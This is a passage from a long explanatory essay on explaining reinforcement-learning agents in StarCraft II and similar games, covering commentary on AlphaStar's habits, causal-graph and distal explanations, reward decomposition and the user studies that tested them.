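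If the extra workers were protection against losses, they may also explain why AlphaStar did not build walls. A player who can lose five workers without serious harm has less to fear from two Adepts. An explainer that treated each habit separately would miss this connection, and a commentator who noticed it would still have to show that the agent's choices depended on it.

### Why ten wins were weak evidence

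The experts revised their opinions mainly because AlphaStar won. But a strong player can win in spite of a bad habit, so ten straight wins can't show which of AlphaStar's habits, if any, did harm.

AlphaStar may also have won largely through precise control of its units in fights. DeepMind denies this, arguing that the agents' advantage must have come from better decisions because they averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, took 350 milliseconds to react, and played almost as well when limited to a camera view. But DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Artosis thought AlphaStar clearly controlled its units better when both sides used the same mobile fighters. The first question in his review was how the agents that beat TLO had won, since they had seemed unremarkable at both unit control and economic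 management.

Facing a different agent in each of the match's five games made the problem worse for MaNa. He was looking for tendencies in a single opponent, but each agent had its own habits. If he saw a wall in one game and none in the next, he might have been comparing two agents. Viewers could have avoided this mistake if the screen had identified the agent. The later Grandmaster version would be easier to study, because DeepMind used a single network for each race and released all its replays from the official server. MaNa said he could still spot some weaknesses in this version.

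Artosis admitted that he could not explain many of AlphaStar's moves. Its units often walked a short way, turned round and turned back again for no reason he could find. "You don't want to just rationalize everything," he warned. Penney and colleagues distinguish between asking why this agent did something and asking why anyone would do it. Artosis's reasons for the extra workers answer the second question. They may teach viewers a good deal about StarCraft, but they could also give viewers a wrong picture of the agent, which Penney and colleagues think might do more harm than good.

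### When players and win rates disagree

Experienced players can also make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to winning. In *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) extended the earlier study in which 20 players assessed StarCraft programs. They recruited 45 players, divided equally into novices, medium players and experts, to play against 18 of the best programs from competitions between 2011 and 2015. These programs played the original StarCraft and were far weaker than AlphaStar, and the human players won 237 of the 270 games.

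After each game, the player rated the program from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including decision-making, unit control and overall performance. The researchers also ran a tournament of 9,450 games among 15 of the programs. The players' ranking had almost no correlation with the tournament ranking (0.018, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Players rated the Skynet programs highly, but those programs did very poorly in the tournament. The opposite was true of a program called Overkill.

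Players complained that the programs stuck to their original plan after scouting the enemy, ignored terrain, and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. These criticisms are useful because a program that doesn't adapt can beat other programs but may be easy for a person to outwit. The tournament measured success against programs, so the difference between its results and the players' judgments doesn't prove the players wrong.

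The players may also have overlooked some improvement in how well the programs played against people, however. The six programs from 2015 caused 45 per cent of the human losses, winning about 15 of 90 games, while the twelve older ones won about 18 of 180. Yet the players rated the newer programs no higher. Their ratings for decision-making, human likeness, economic management and overall performance were also so closely correlated that Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as equivalent. Players may have formed one general impression of a program and used it for all four ratings. If so, their ratings of decision-making partly reflected how closely a program's play resembled their own.

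The experts watching AlphaStar began with the same standard. When it kept winning, they dropped some of their criticisms and then had to find reasons for moves they would have faulted in a weaker program.

### Explanation methods have been tried only on smaller agents

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to apply an explanation method to AlphaStar. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) judges AlphaStar's play from the outside, as the commentators did. It compares AlphaStar with an agent built on a language model, which writes out an analysis of the situation along with its decisions. In one example, AlphaStar does not build defences against enemy Oracles, and the paper treats this as a failure to foresee the danger. But Artosis had suggested that AlphaStar's spare workers were its defence against Oracles. The paper also calls AlphaStar's strategies opaque, which is a good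 reason not to assume that AlphaStar had overlooked the threat.

*BET* (2024) explains an agent that plays a small StarCraft II battle, controlling two units against a single defensive structure. The method picks out critical moments in the agent's play, from which its developers identify four stages: advancing, surrounding the structure, attacking, and repeatedly striking and retreating. The method also estimates what small change to a situation would make the agent choose wrongly. Such estimates could help answer questions like the one about ramps, where observers wanted to know when a usually successful move would fail.

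*Escaping Local Views* (2026) tests its agents by altering their internal concepts. The agents learn to represent a fight through numbered concepts, one of which becomes less active when a particular enemy moves away or dies. In a fight that the agents normally won every time, fixing any of three concepts at zero reduced their win rate to 10 per cent or less, while fixing the same concepts at one gave win rates of 30 to 70 per cent. Each result comes from only ten games, and such extreme settings may simply disrupt the network. Still, the test shows that the agents' success depended on these concepts. Nobody could establish by watching replays that AlphaStar's success depended on its pylon or its extra workers.

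Both methods deal with short fights between a few units. AlphaStar's oddest habits involved its economy and base layout, and their effects might not appear for several minutes.

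## Causal graphs of a StarCraft II agent's actions

Artosis could suggest what AlphaStar's pylon and extra workers were good for, but he had no model of the game that linked a building to its effects several minutes later. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built such a model for a much simpler StarCraft II agent. Their program uses it to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions, which professional commentators seldom answer.

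### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes a situation using variables and equations that show how the variables depend on one another. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper by the same team, gives the example of a robot that brings coffee to a user. Whether it is raining is an exogenous variable, meaning its value comes from outside the model. Whether the robot has coffee, where it is and whether the user has coffee are endogenous variables, whose values depend on other variables in the model. A structural equation sets "the user has coffee" to 1 if the robot has coffee and has reached the user, and to 0 otherwise. In a graph of the model, arrows run from each variable to the variables whose equations include it.

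The equations can also show what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose that, under another equation, the robot gets wet if it is raining and it has no umbrella. To find out whether a wet robot would have stayed dry with an umbrella, a researcher leaves the rain variable unchanged, sets the umbrella variable to 1 (an intervention) and recalculates. A record of past deliveries could give the wrong answer, because a robot that takes its umbrella only on rainy days may be wetter, on average, when it carries one.

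In this framework, the cause of an event is a set of variables for which some other values would have prevented the event. An explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know.

### Arrows that depend on the action

Madumal and colleagues extend these models by labelling every arrow with an action, and call the result an action influence model. An ordinary model has one equation for each endogenous variable, but an action influence model has a separate equation for each action that affects the variable.

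Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a fighting unit and attacking. Nine variables describe the game. They are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the army's size, health and location, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Barracks train soldiers, and supply depots raise the number of soldiers a player can have. The size of the army $A_n$ therefore depends on the numbers of depots $S$ and barracks $B$, but only when the agent takes the action $A_m$, training a unit:

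$$A_n=F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B)$$

The researchers drew the arrows by hand. The program fitted the equations by regression while the agent was training. At every step, it stored the state, action, reward and next state, and it used each stored step to update only the equations for the action taken. With linear regression, for example, the equation above becomes $w_0+w_1S+w_2B$, and the program adjusts the three weights to fit the recorded army sizes.

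To check the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action. The program compares each variable's current value with the value its equation predicts, and picks the action linked to the largest difference. This assumes the agent will correct whichever variable is furthest from its ideal value. The predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft. In five standard test tasks, such as balancing a pole, the best results ranged from 57 to 86 per cent. Madumal and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always predicting the agent's most common action, which could also be high when there are only four actions.

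### Why supply depots and not barracks?

A complete explanation of an action follows the graph's arrows from the variable the action changes to the final variables, which represent the agent's rewards. For example, the explanation of why the agent built a supply depot runs from depots to the size of the army, and then to destroyed units and buildings.

In a large graph, such a chain would be too long to read. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the last variable before the rewards, and the rewards. In a chain from depots to barracks to factories to tanks to destroyed buildings, it would leave out the barracks and the factories. In the simplified game, it keeps the whole chain.

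A contrastive explanation compares the causal chain for the action the agent took with the chain for the action the viewer expected, and reports only the differences. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and the viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the current state with a counterfactual state in which the agent would have preferred barracks.

| Variable | Current state | Counterfactual state |
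|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs. A template turns this difference into the answer that building a depot to have more depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The answer contains less information than the comparison it is based on. It does not tell the viewer that the agent has one depot and would wait until it had three before building barracks, which would help the viewer predict what it does next. It also leaves out the army, because the army has 22 units in both states, so the viewer doesn't learn that depots help to destroy the enemy by allowing a larger army.

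It is also unclear how the program arrives at three depots. According to the definition, it should keep the current values of whatever leads to the barracks action and simulate what follows from it. But building barracks affects the army and the fighting, not the number of depots. The paper says elsewhere that the explanation needs the best value of $S$ at that moment, so the 3 presumably comes from the equation for depots.

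Gajcin and Dusparic contrast this approach with that of van der Waa and colleagues, who run both behaviours in the game and compare the results. This approach uses the causal model in place of the game, so its answers can be no better than the graph and the fitted equations.

### The study with 120 viewers

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, 30 in each of four groups. The first group saw abstract causal explanations like the one above. The second saw a more detailed version, whose graph included the smaller actions that make up each of the four actions. The third saw "relevant variable" explanations, which state only that an action is likely to increase some variable. The fourth saw the game without explanations.

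The participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips from a game against StarCraft's built-in opponent. After each clip, they could ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent had taken one action or hadn't taken another. Each answer came with the relevant part of the graph.

Participants then completed eight prediction tasks. In each, they watched a new 10-second clip and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The table also gives the share of correct answers, derived from the paper's second scoring, in which "I don't know" earned 0.

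| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

Even the group without explanations probably learned something from watching, although the two lower groups scored close to the 8 points that someone would get by answering "I don't know" every time. The two scorings differ so little that only about six of the 960 answers can have been "I don't know", so participants nearly always chose an action. If each task offered three actions, pure guessing would have earned about 5.3 points.

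Each p-value below estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance if the two kinds of explanation worked equally well. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal and none | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Abstract causal and relevant variable | 1.97 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal and none | 1.67 | 0.097 |
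| Detailed causal and relevant variable | 1.23 | 0.316 |
| Abstract causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variable and none | 0.43 | 0.930 |

The abstract explanations helped viewers answer about 1.2 more of the eight prediction questions correctly than no explanation did, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of an answer to two answers. The detailed explanations came from the same kind of causal model but did not do significantly better than either baseline. How short an explanation is may matter as much as whether it is causal.

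Participants could solve half of the tasks using a chain of causes they had already seen, with different numbers. The other tasks required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. Their scores were not significantly related to their experience of StarCraft or to the number of questions they asked. If the explanations caused the gain, it is a little surprising that asking more questions was not linked to higher scores, since people who asked more saw more explanations. However, in a group of 30, a correlation would have to be fairly strong to be significant.

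Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The difference in whether people felt they understood was 0.40 points, which was not significant. Only the abstract causal explanations' rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than that of the group without explanations.

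The team had also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. They found no significant effect on people's confidence in the agent or on whether it seemed predictable, reliable or safe. They suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, explanations that raised trust would have misled people. The study did not measure whether anyone's trust matched how well the agent played.

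### Why an action is good and why the agent chose it

*Distal Explanations* criticises its own method because the structural equations model the environment, not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore give reasons why an action would be a good idea, which may not be the reasons the agent chose it.

Suppose an agent chooses among its four actions at random, and a viewer asks why it built a supply depot. The program would find the same chain in the same hand-drawn graph and answer that depots lead to an army, which leads to destroyed enemies. That is true of the game, but this agent had no reason for building the depot. Like Artosis's account of the pylon, the program's answers are rationalisations unless further evidence links them to the policy.

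The 94.7 per cent accuracy is some evidence of that kind, since the equations could not have predicted this agent's actions so well if the agent had ignored their variables. But the program uses one procedure to predict actions and another to explain them. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) identifies poor prediction accuracy as the problem with the equations. That criticism is fair for some of the other test tasks, but better accuracy alone would not make the equations a model of the agent rather than of the game.

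### A decision tree in place of the equations

The distal model replaces the equations with a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the agent's policy. To find out why the agent acted, a researcher can read the conditions on the path through the tree. To keep the tree readable, the team allows it no more endpoints than the agent has actions.

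For StarCraft, the small tree has four endpoints and at most three yes-or-no questions. It predicted the agent's action correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 94.7 per cent for the best equations and 86.0 per cent for a tree with no size limit. The small tree also did better than the equations in all five other tasks, by 0.7 to 19 percentage points.

The surrogate is more useful for answering the question about barracks. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the nearest test in the tree is whether it has more than two barracks. The program lowers the number to 1.99, which changes the tree's prediction to "build barracks", and the explanation contrasts the two numbers. A viewer can conclude that the agent would have built another barracks if it had had two or fewer, and can check this against later games.

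However, the program reports a variable from the tree only if it also lies on the hand-drawn chain from the action to the rewards. In another example, the tree predicts a supply depot because the agent has four army units and one barracks. The program drops the barracks because the chain for depots does not pass through them. The number of barracks may well have affected the agent's choice, so this filter can make an explanation tidier but less faithful.

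Even without the filter, a tree that matches the agent's choices 97 per cent of the time may be using different criteria. Its errors may also occur in unusual situations, as KataGo's did with rings of stones, which is when StarCraft viewers tended to ask "why".

### What people mention when they explain an agent

The team also wanted explanations to resemble those that people give. They asked 30 people to watch the StarCraft agent, predict its next action and explain its behaviour in their own words, eight times each. Ten had seen causal explanations beforehand, ten had seen relevant-variable explanations and ten had seen none. The researchers broke the 240 explanations into short pieces and labelled the ideas in each.

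People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of depots. References to time were the next most common, mainly to what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack. People in all three groups mentioned causes, including those who had not seen causal explanations.

The team connects the remarks about the future with opportunity chains, a term from psychology for sequences in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes overnight, and someone slips on the ice the next day. Similarly, barracks make it possible to train the soldiers who cause destruction. The researchers use "distal action" for the later action that the current one makes possible.

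The study may have overestimated how naturally people think of an agent's future actions when explaining its behavior, because participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action.

The team trained a small recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, on the agent's recent states and actions to predict the distal action, which is the later action that depends most on the current one. The program adds the predicted action to the explanation if it lies on the same causal chain. If a user asks why the agent trained a marine and did not build barracks, the explanation is that the army is below the optimal number of 18, training a marine enables an attack, and the goal is to destroy units and buildings.

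The 18 is puzzling, because the values given for this example are 10 units now and 5 in the counterfactual. "Optimal" is also the wrong word for a threshold in the tree, because the threshold marks where the agent tends to change its action, and a weak agent may switch at a bad moment.

### Ninety viewers and three scenarios

Ninety people then tested the distal model in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent fights an enemy base, as before. In the rescue scenario, it has to find a missing unit and fly it home. In the collaborative scenario, the participant and the agent each control half of a map and have to construct a series of buildings together. Each participant went through all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with distal explanations, and made four predictions in each. In the collaborative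 scenario, participants chose their own next action, and the right answer was the one that best supported the agent.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives 53 per cent for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario when it compares them with no explanation, and 50 per cent when it compares them with distal ones.)

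Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one, where the difference was large. People's ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about 40 per cent of the ratings for distal explanations were the highest possible, compared with about 20 per cent for causal explanations.

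The team does not know why the advantage was so much larger there. One possible reason is that distal explanations name the next action. Someone who has to support an agent through a fixed series of buildings needs to know the order, and these explanations give it one step at a time. That would help in practice, but it is closer to learning a build order than to learning why the agent follows it.

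The column for causal explanations comes closest to repeating the 120-person study. In the adversarial scenario, the gain over no explanation was 15 percentage points, the same as in the first study, but the evidence for it is weaker. The difference is significant (p = 0.019) if all 120 answers in each condition are treated as independent, but each person gave four of them. A test that uses one score per person gives p = 0.056. In the other two scenarios, causal explanations brought no significant gain by either test.

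So the first result looks real for one simplified game, but nobody outside the team seems to have repeated it. Related work gives a reason for caution. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that showed how changing an earlier action could have prevented a car crash in a driving simulation. Viewers who saw these explanations later identified the right change in 42.59 per cent of new crashes, compared with 42.22 per cent for viewers who saw which action to change but not what to do instead. The researchers suggest the task may have been too complex, since participants had to follow longer chains of events.

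### Learning the graph from play

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the hand-drawn graph is a weakness. They argue that people can easily write down the direction of each arrow and then test it with data, but concede that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses a program to find the arrows from the record of the agent's play. For each pair of variables, the program tests whether one still helps to predict the other at the next step once all the rest are known. If so, it draws an arrow. A neural network then predicts each variable from its possible causes, giving them weights that change with the action. The program keeps the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold, so each action has its own graph, as in an action influence model.

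To explain an action, the program uses this model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next few steps, then highlights every path from the action to a reward. Because the simulation includes the agent's later choices, the chain depends on the policy in a way that the chains of Madumal and colleagues did not.

Yu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft II mini-game in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The agent's only decision is whether to build workers, marines, barracks, supply depots or nothing. In their example, the agent builds depots, then barracks at the next two steps, then marines, and receives the reward of six marines only at the last step. The chain shows that the depots were needed for both the barracks and the marines, though no researcher had told the program these rules.

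The learned graph also has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although every StarCraft player knows that workers gather it. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had seldom tried building more workers, so the record held too little evidence of the effect. The graph would mislead a viewer who wants to learn StarCraft, but it would be valuable to one who wants to understand the agent, because the missing arrow could explain why the agent doesn't build more workers.

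This reading has some support because the agent learned partly from games simulated with the same model. If extra workers bring no money in the simulation, the agent has no reason to build them. When researchers fit a causal model to an agent after its training, as Yu and colleagues did for an agent that lands a spacecraft, the model has not influenced what the agent learned.

In a test environment where the correct arrows were known, the method identified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly. Using only the neural network's weights, without first searching for arrows, gave 90.0 per cent. In StarCraft, using only the weights also produced false causes, such as the passage of time increasing the number of depots. The main paper reports no test with viewers.

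### Causal methods of 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that arrows labelled with actions are a poor fit for strategy games with many units. Attacking units can do little except attack, so a graph will always contain an arrow labelled "attack" from those units to the enemy's base. Viewers could already see this by watching the game. *CausalXRL* therefore drops the action labels and looks for influences between the numbers of different units.

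They tested this on MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid with no fog of war. For each pair of unit types, their program estimates how much one more unit of the first type would change the number of the second, with everything else the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

$Y(1)$ is the change with the extra unit, $Y(0)$ is the change without it, and $X$ stands for the other variables. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of its estimates have the same sign. In one position, the graph linked blue's barracks to blue's ranged units, and linked those units to a fall in red's heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed one of red's heavy units.

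The estimates are causal only if the variables include everything that affects both of the variables an arrow connects. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do, but unit counts leave out the units' positions and health. A player whose army is close to the enemy's base may build different units and also destroy more enemy units, and the estimates could wrongly include the extra destruction as an effect of the units built.

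Eight experienced strategy players tried the system. Asked what would happen a few steps later, they got 8 of 8 answers right with the causal graph and 4 of 8 without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier positions and see which features had most influenced the agent. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, and there are too few answers to support a stronger claim. One player at first needed help interpreting a pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other, which meant that the agent had to choose which to produce.

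Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its "internal reasoning or neural computations". In a simplified MicroRTS, the graphs predicted 86.0 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene on the agent's actions instead of relying on records of normal play. They add a small random change to each action before it takes effect:

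$$A_t \;\rightarrow\; A_t+\delta A_t,\qquad \delta A_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_t)$$

They then measure how the total reward changes, and compress the results into a model whose two variables are the reward and the pattern of behaviour that most affects it. The model has to respond to the changes roughly as the real system does. They use this method to find biases and failures in agents that control a pendulum and a table-tennis robot.

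Because the researchers make the changes themselves, they can be more confident that an effect is causal. But the method explains why a policy succeeds or fails (the credit assignment problem), not why it prefers its actions. It also suits numerical actions, such as the force on a joint. An action like "build barracks" can't be changed slightly, although a researcher could replace some of the agent's decisions at random.

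*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) presents another method, which identifies causes within the decision problem the agent is solving. It can give different kinds of answers to the same question, for example by naming the state features or the rewards that caused a choice. Users strongly preferred its explanations, but this doesn't show that they could predict the agent's actions better.

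Newer research does not always address the criticism in *Distal Explanations*. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learns, alongside the policy, how the state changes after each action, so the model still describes the environment. Its explanations varied 82 per cent less between similar situations than random ones did, but random explanations are an easy standard to beat.

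### From nine variables to a full match

Both StarCraft agents explained with causal graphs played small parts of the game. Madumal and colleagues' model has nine variables and four actions, so it needs at most 36 equations. AlphaStar had far too many possible actions to model this way, so someone would first have to group them.

Grouping and the choice of variables can both remove what viewers want to know. AlphaStar's pylon was strange because it stood inside MaNa's base, but a graph that only counts buildings would treat it like any other pylon. The nine variables do not include money, so the program could never give the explanation that the agent built a depot because it couldn't afford barracks.

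A hand-drawn graph of this kind also can't contain loops, although a StarCraft economy has one, since workers bring in money that pays for more workers. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing their arrows from one moment to the next, so that workers can affect money at a later moment, and that money can affect workers later still. But StarCraft's standard interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for their search, so they had to choose six by hand. Zhang and colleagues' search is much faster, but they too rely on experts to pick the variables, and they expect difficulty with hundreds.

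A language model could draft the graph. In *PillagerBench* (2025), agents play a competitive team game in Minecraft. A language model writes causal relations from a description of the game and revises them after each round. The agents use the graph to choose their actions, not to explain them. The paper notes that not every relation can be tested by intervening, so the method has to rely on observation.

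Observation may not be enough to choose between graphs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that several models of an environment can fit the same data but imply different best actions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), which applied a related method to records of therapy sessions, acknowledges that the usefulness of its explanations depends crucially on the causal model chosen. In a full StarCraft match, hidden information adds to this difficulty. A graph of events on the map could not explain a decision that the agent based on a wrong guess about the enemy's base.

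Researchers have likewise applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026).

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes a model that predicts the game in more detail, forecasting the economy, construction and individual units to help a language model revise its decisions. In one case, the language model proposed building a supply depot. The forecast showed that five seconds later the player would have only 50 minerals left and a depot 23 per cent complete, despite already having room for 18 more units. These figures would make a good answer to "why not build a depot?", and a viewer could understand them immediately. But the forecast covers only five seconds, which is too short to explain a habit like AlphaStar's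 building of extra workers.

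## Reward bars and structured reviews tested on viewers

A causal graph of StarCraft describes the game, so researchers need separate evidence that an agent's choices depended on the graph. Reward decomposition avoids this problem by changing how the agent learns. The agent separately estimates each kind of reward, such as damage dealt or damage taken, and adds the estimates to choose an action. A viewer can then see the numbers that produced the choice.

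### A value made of named parts

Others had used reward decomposition to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use it to explain an agent's preferences. Many games suit the method because their rewards already have several parts. For Dota 2, OpenAI trained its program on a sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, the agent receives one number for each reward type $c$ and learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for it:

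$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, a program subtracts the values part by part:

$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

It can draw each difference as a bar, with advantages of $a_1$ above the line and disadvantages below. In the following invented example, an agent in a strategy game attacks an enemy fort, and a viewer asks why it didn't attack an enemy tank.

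| Part | Attack fort | Attack tank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies destroyed | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Damage dealt | 55 | 35 | +20 |
| Damage to itself | −20 | −25 | +5 |
| Damage to friendly towns | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Total | 45 | 30 | +15 |

The fort's total is 15 points better, but only the differences show that the agent accepts more damage to friendly towns in return for destroying more enemies.

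Ten or more bars would be too many for most viewers, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

The program adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds $d$. In the example, $d$ is 40. The advantage of 30 is too small by itself, but 30 and 20 make 50, so the program can leave out the 5.

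It then looks for the disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary. Without its smallest member, the set is worth

$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

which here is 50 − 20 = 30. The program picks the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$, and the 40 points for the towns are enough. In words, the agent attacks the fort because it expects to destroy and damage more enemies, which outweighs the extra harm to friendly towns.

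This explanation doesn't show why the agent predicts harm to the towns. The method also needs a reward with several meaningful parts, and a chess program that learns only from the final result has just one.

### When the parts predict the wrong future

The parts may misrepresent the agent's prospects, depending on how it learned them. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each part as if the agent would then pursue only that reward. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent reached the square next to the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until the game ended.

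Taking the treasure would end the game, while walking into the wall left both the gold and the treasure available. The agent therefore counted both toward that move's value, though it never went on to collect either. The bars faithfully explain why the agent chose the wall, but a viewer who took them as a forecast would wrongly expect it to collect the gold next.

Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this by updating all the parts for the same next action, the one with the highest total:

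$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The arrow means that each update moves the old value part of the way towards the new one. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world the parts came very close to the exact values.

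They also looked at an agent that lands a spacecraft. Such agents often receive extra rewards to guide their training, in this case for flying slowly and getting close to the landing pad. Near the ground, these rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. In another version of the agent, some parts of the reward that could only be penalties had large positive estimates, which revealed a training error that would have been hard to see in the total estimate.

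These demonstrations were meant for people who build agents, and the paper reports no user tests of them. According to Saulières, several later projects combined reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

### Bars, maps, both or neither

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken an AI course, though 97 had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games.

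The researchers built a simple game so that everyone would consider the same decisions. The map has four quadrants, and at each decision point the agent must attack the object in one of them. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw reward bars for six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones. A third saw saliency maps. The program made these by changing an object's properties, such as its health or whether it was friendly, and measuring the effect on each bar. The last group saw both the bars and the maps. With six bars for each of four actions and five maps for each bar, a single decision would have 120 maps.

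At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation provided to their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic concepts and adjusted the scores slightly for further insights and errors.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither alone gave a significant improvement over no explanation. When the researchers combined the groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

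The descriptions also differed in what they mentioned. About half of the participants saw reward bars and about half saw saliency maps.

| Point in the description | People who made it | Of these, how many saw the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It considers its future score | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
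| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

The second and fourth differences could easily be due to chance. The first is large but perhaps not very informative. The researchers had told people that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, and maximising the score was one of the four basic concepts, so people who had seen the bars had a head start on the test.

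The third difference, and the most interesting, involves an oddity in the reward bars. They often showed a large expected penalty for harming friends even when the agent attacked an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other choice. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method. The agent sometimes attacked at random during training, and its value estimates still included those attacks after the random moves had stopped. Eight people with no training in AI noticed the oddity, and all of them had seen the reward bars. A commentator watching the game could not have found it, because the attacks looked normal.

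### Why better descriptions did not bring better predictions

No kind of explanation improved predictions consistently, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than guessing. In one such case, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the wrong choice. They needed to know how much the agent's own health mattered to its choice, which the saliency maps could show.

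In another case, 77 per cent of all participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked a fort elsewhere. Most of the people who predicted this correctly had seen reward bars, and one of them explained that destroying a fort would bring more points.

At three decision points, the group that saw everything made the worst predictions and the group without explanations made the best. At one of these points, people without explanations simply picked the enemy with the lowest health and were right. People who saw everything tried to combine health, friendship and the agent's own condition into one rule, and some complained of confusion. At four other points, at least 75 per cent of the group without explanations answered correctly, which left little room for explanations to improve the results.

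Participants who saw both the bars and the maps also took longer. At every decision point, their extra time was more than the sum of the extra time for bars alone and for maps alone. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

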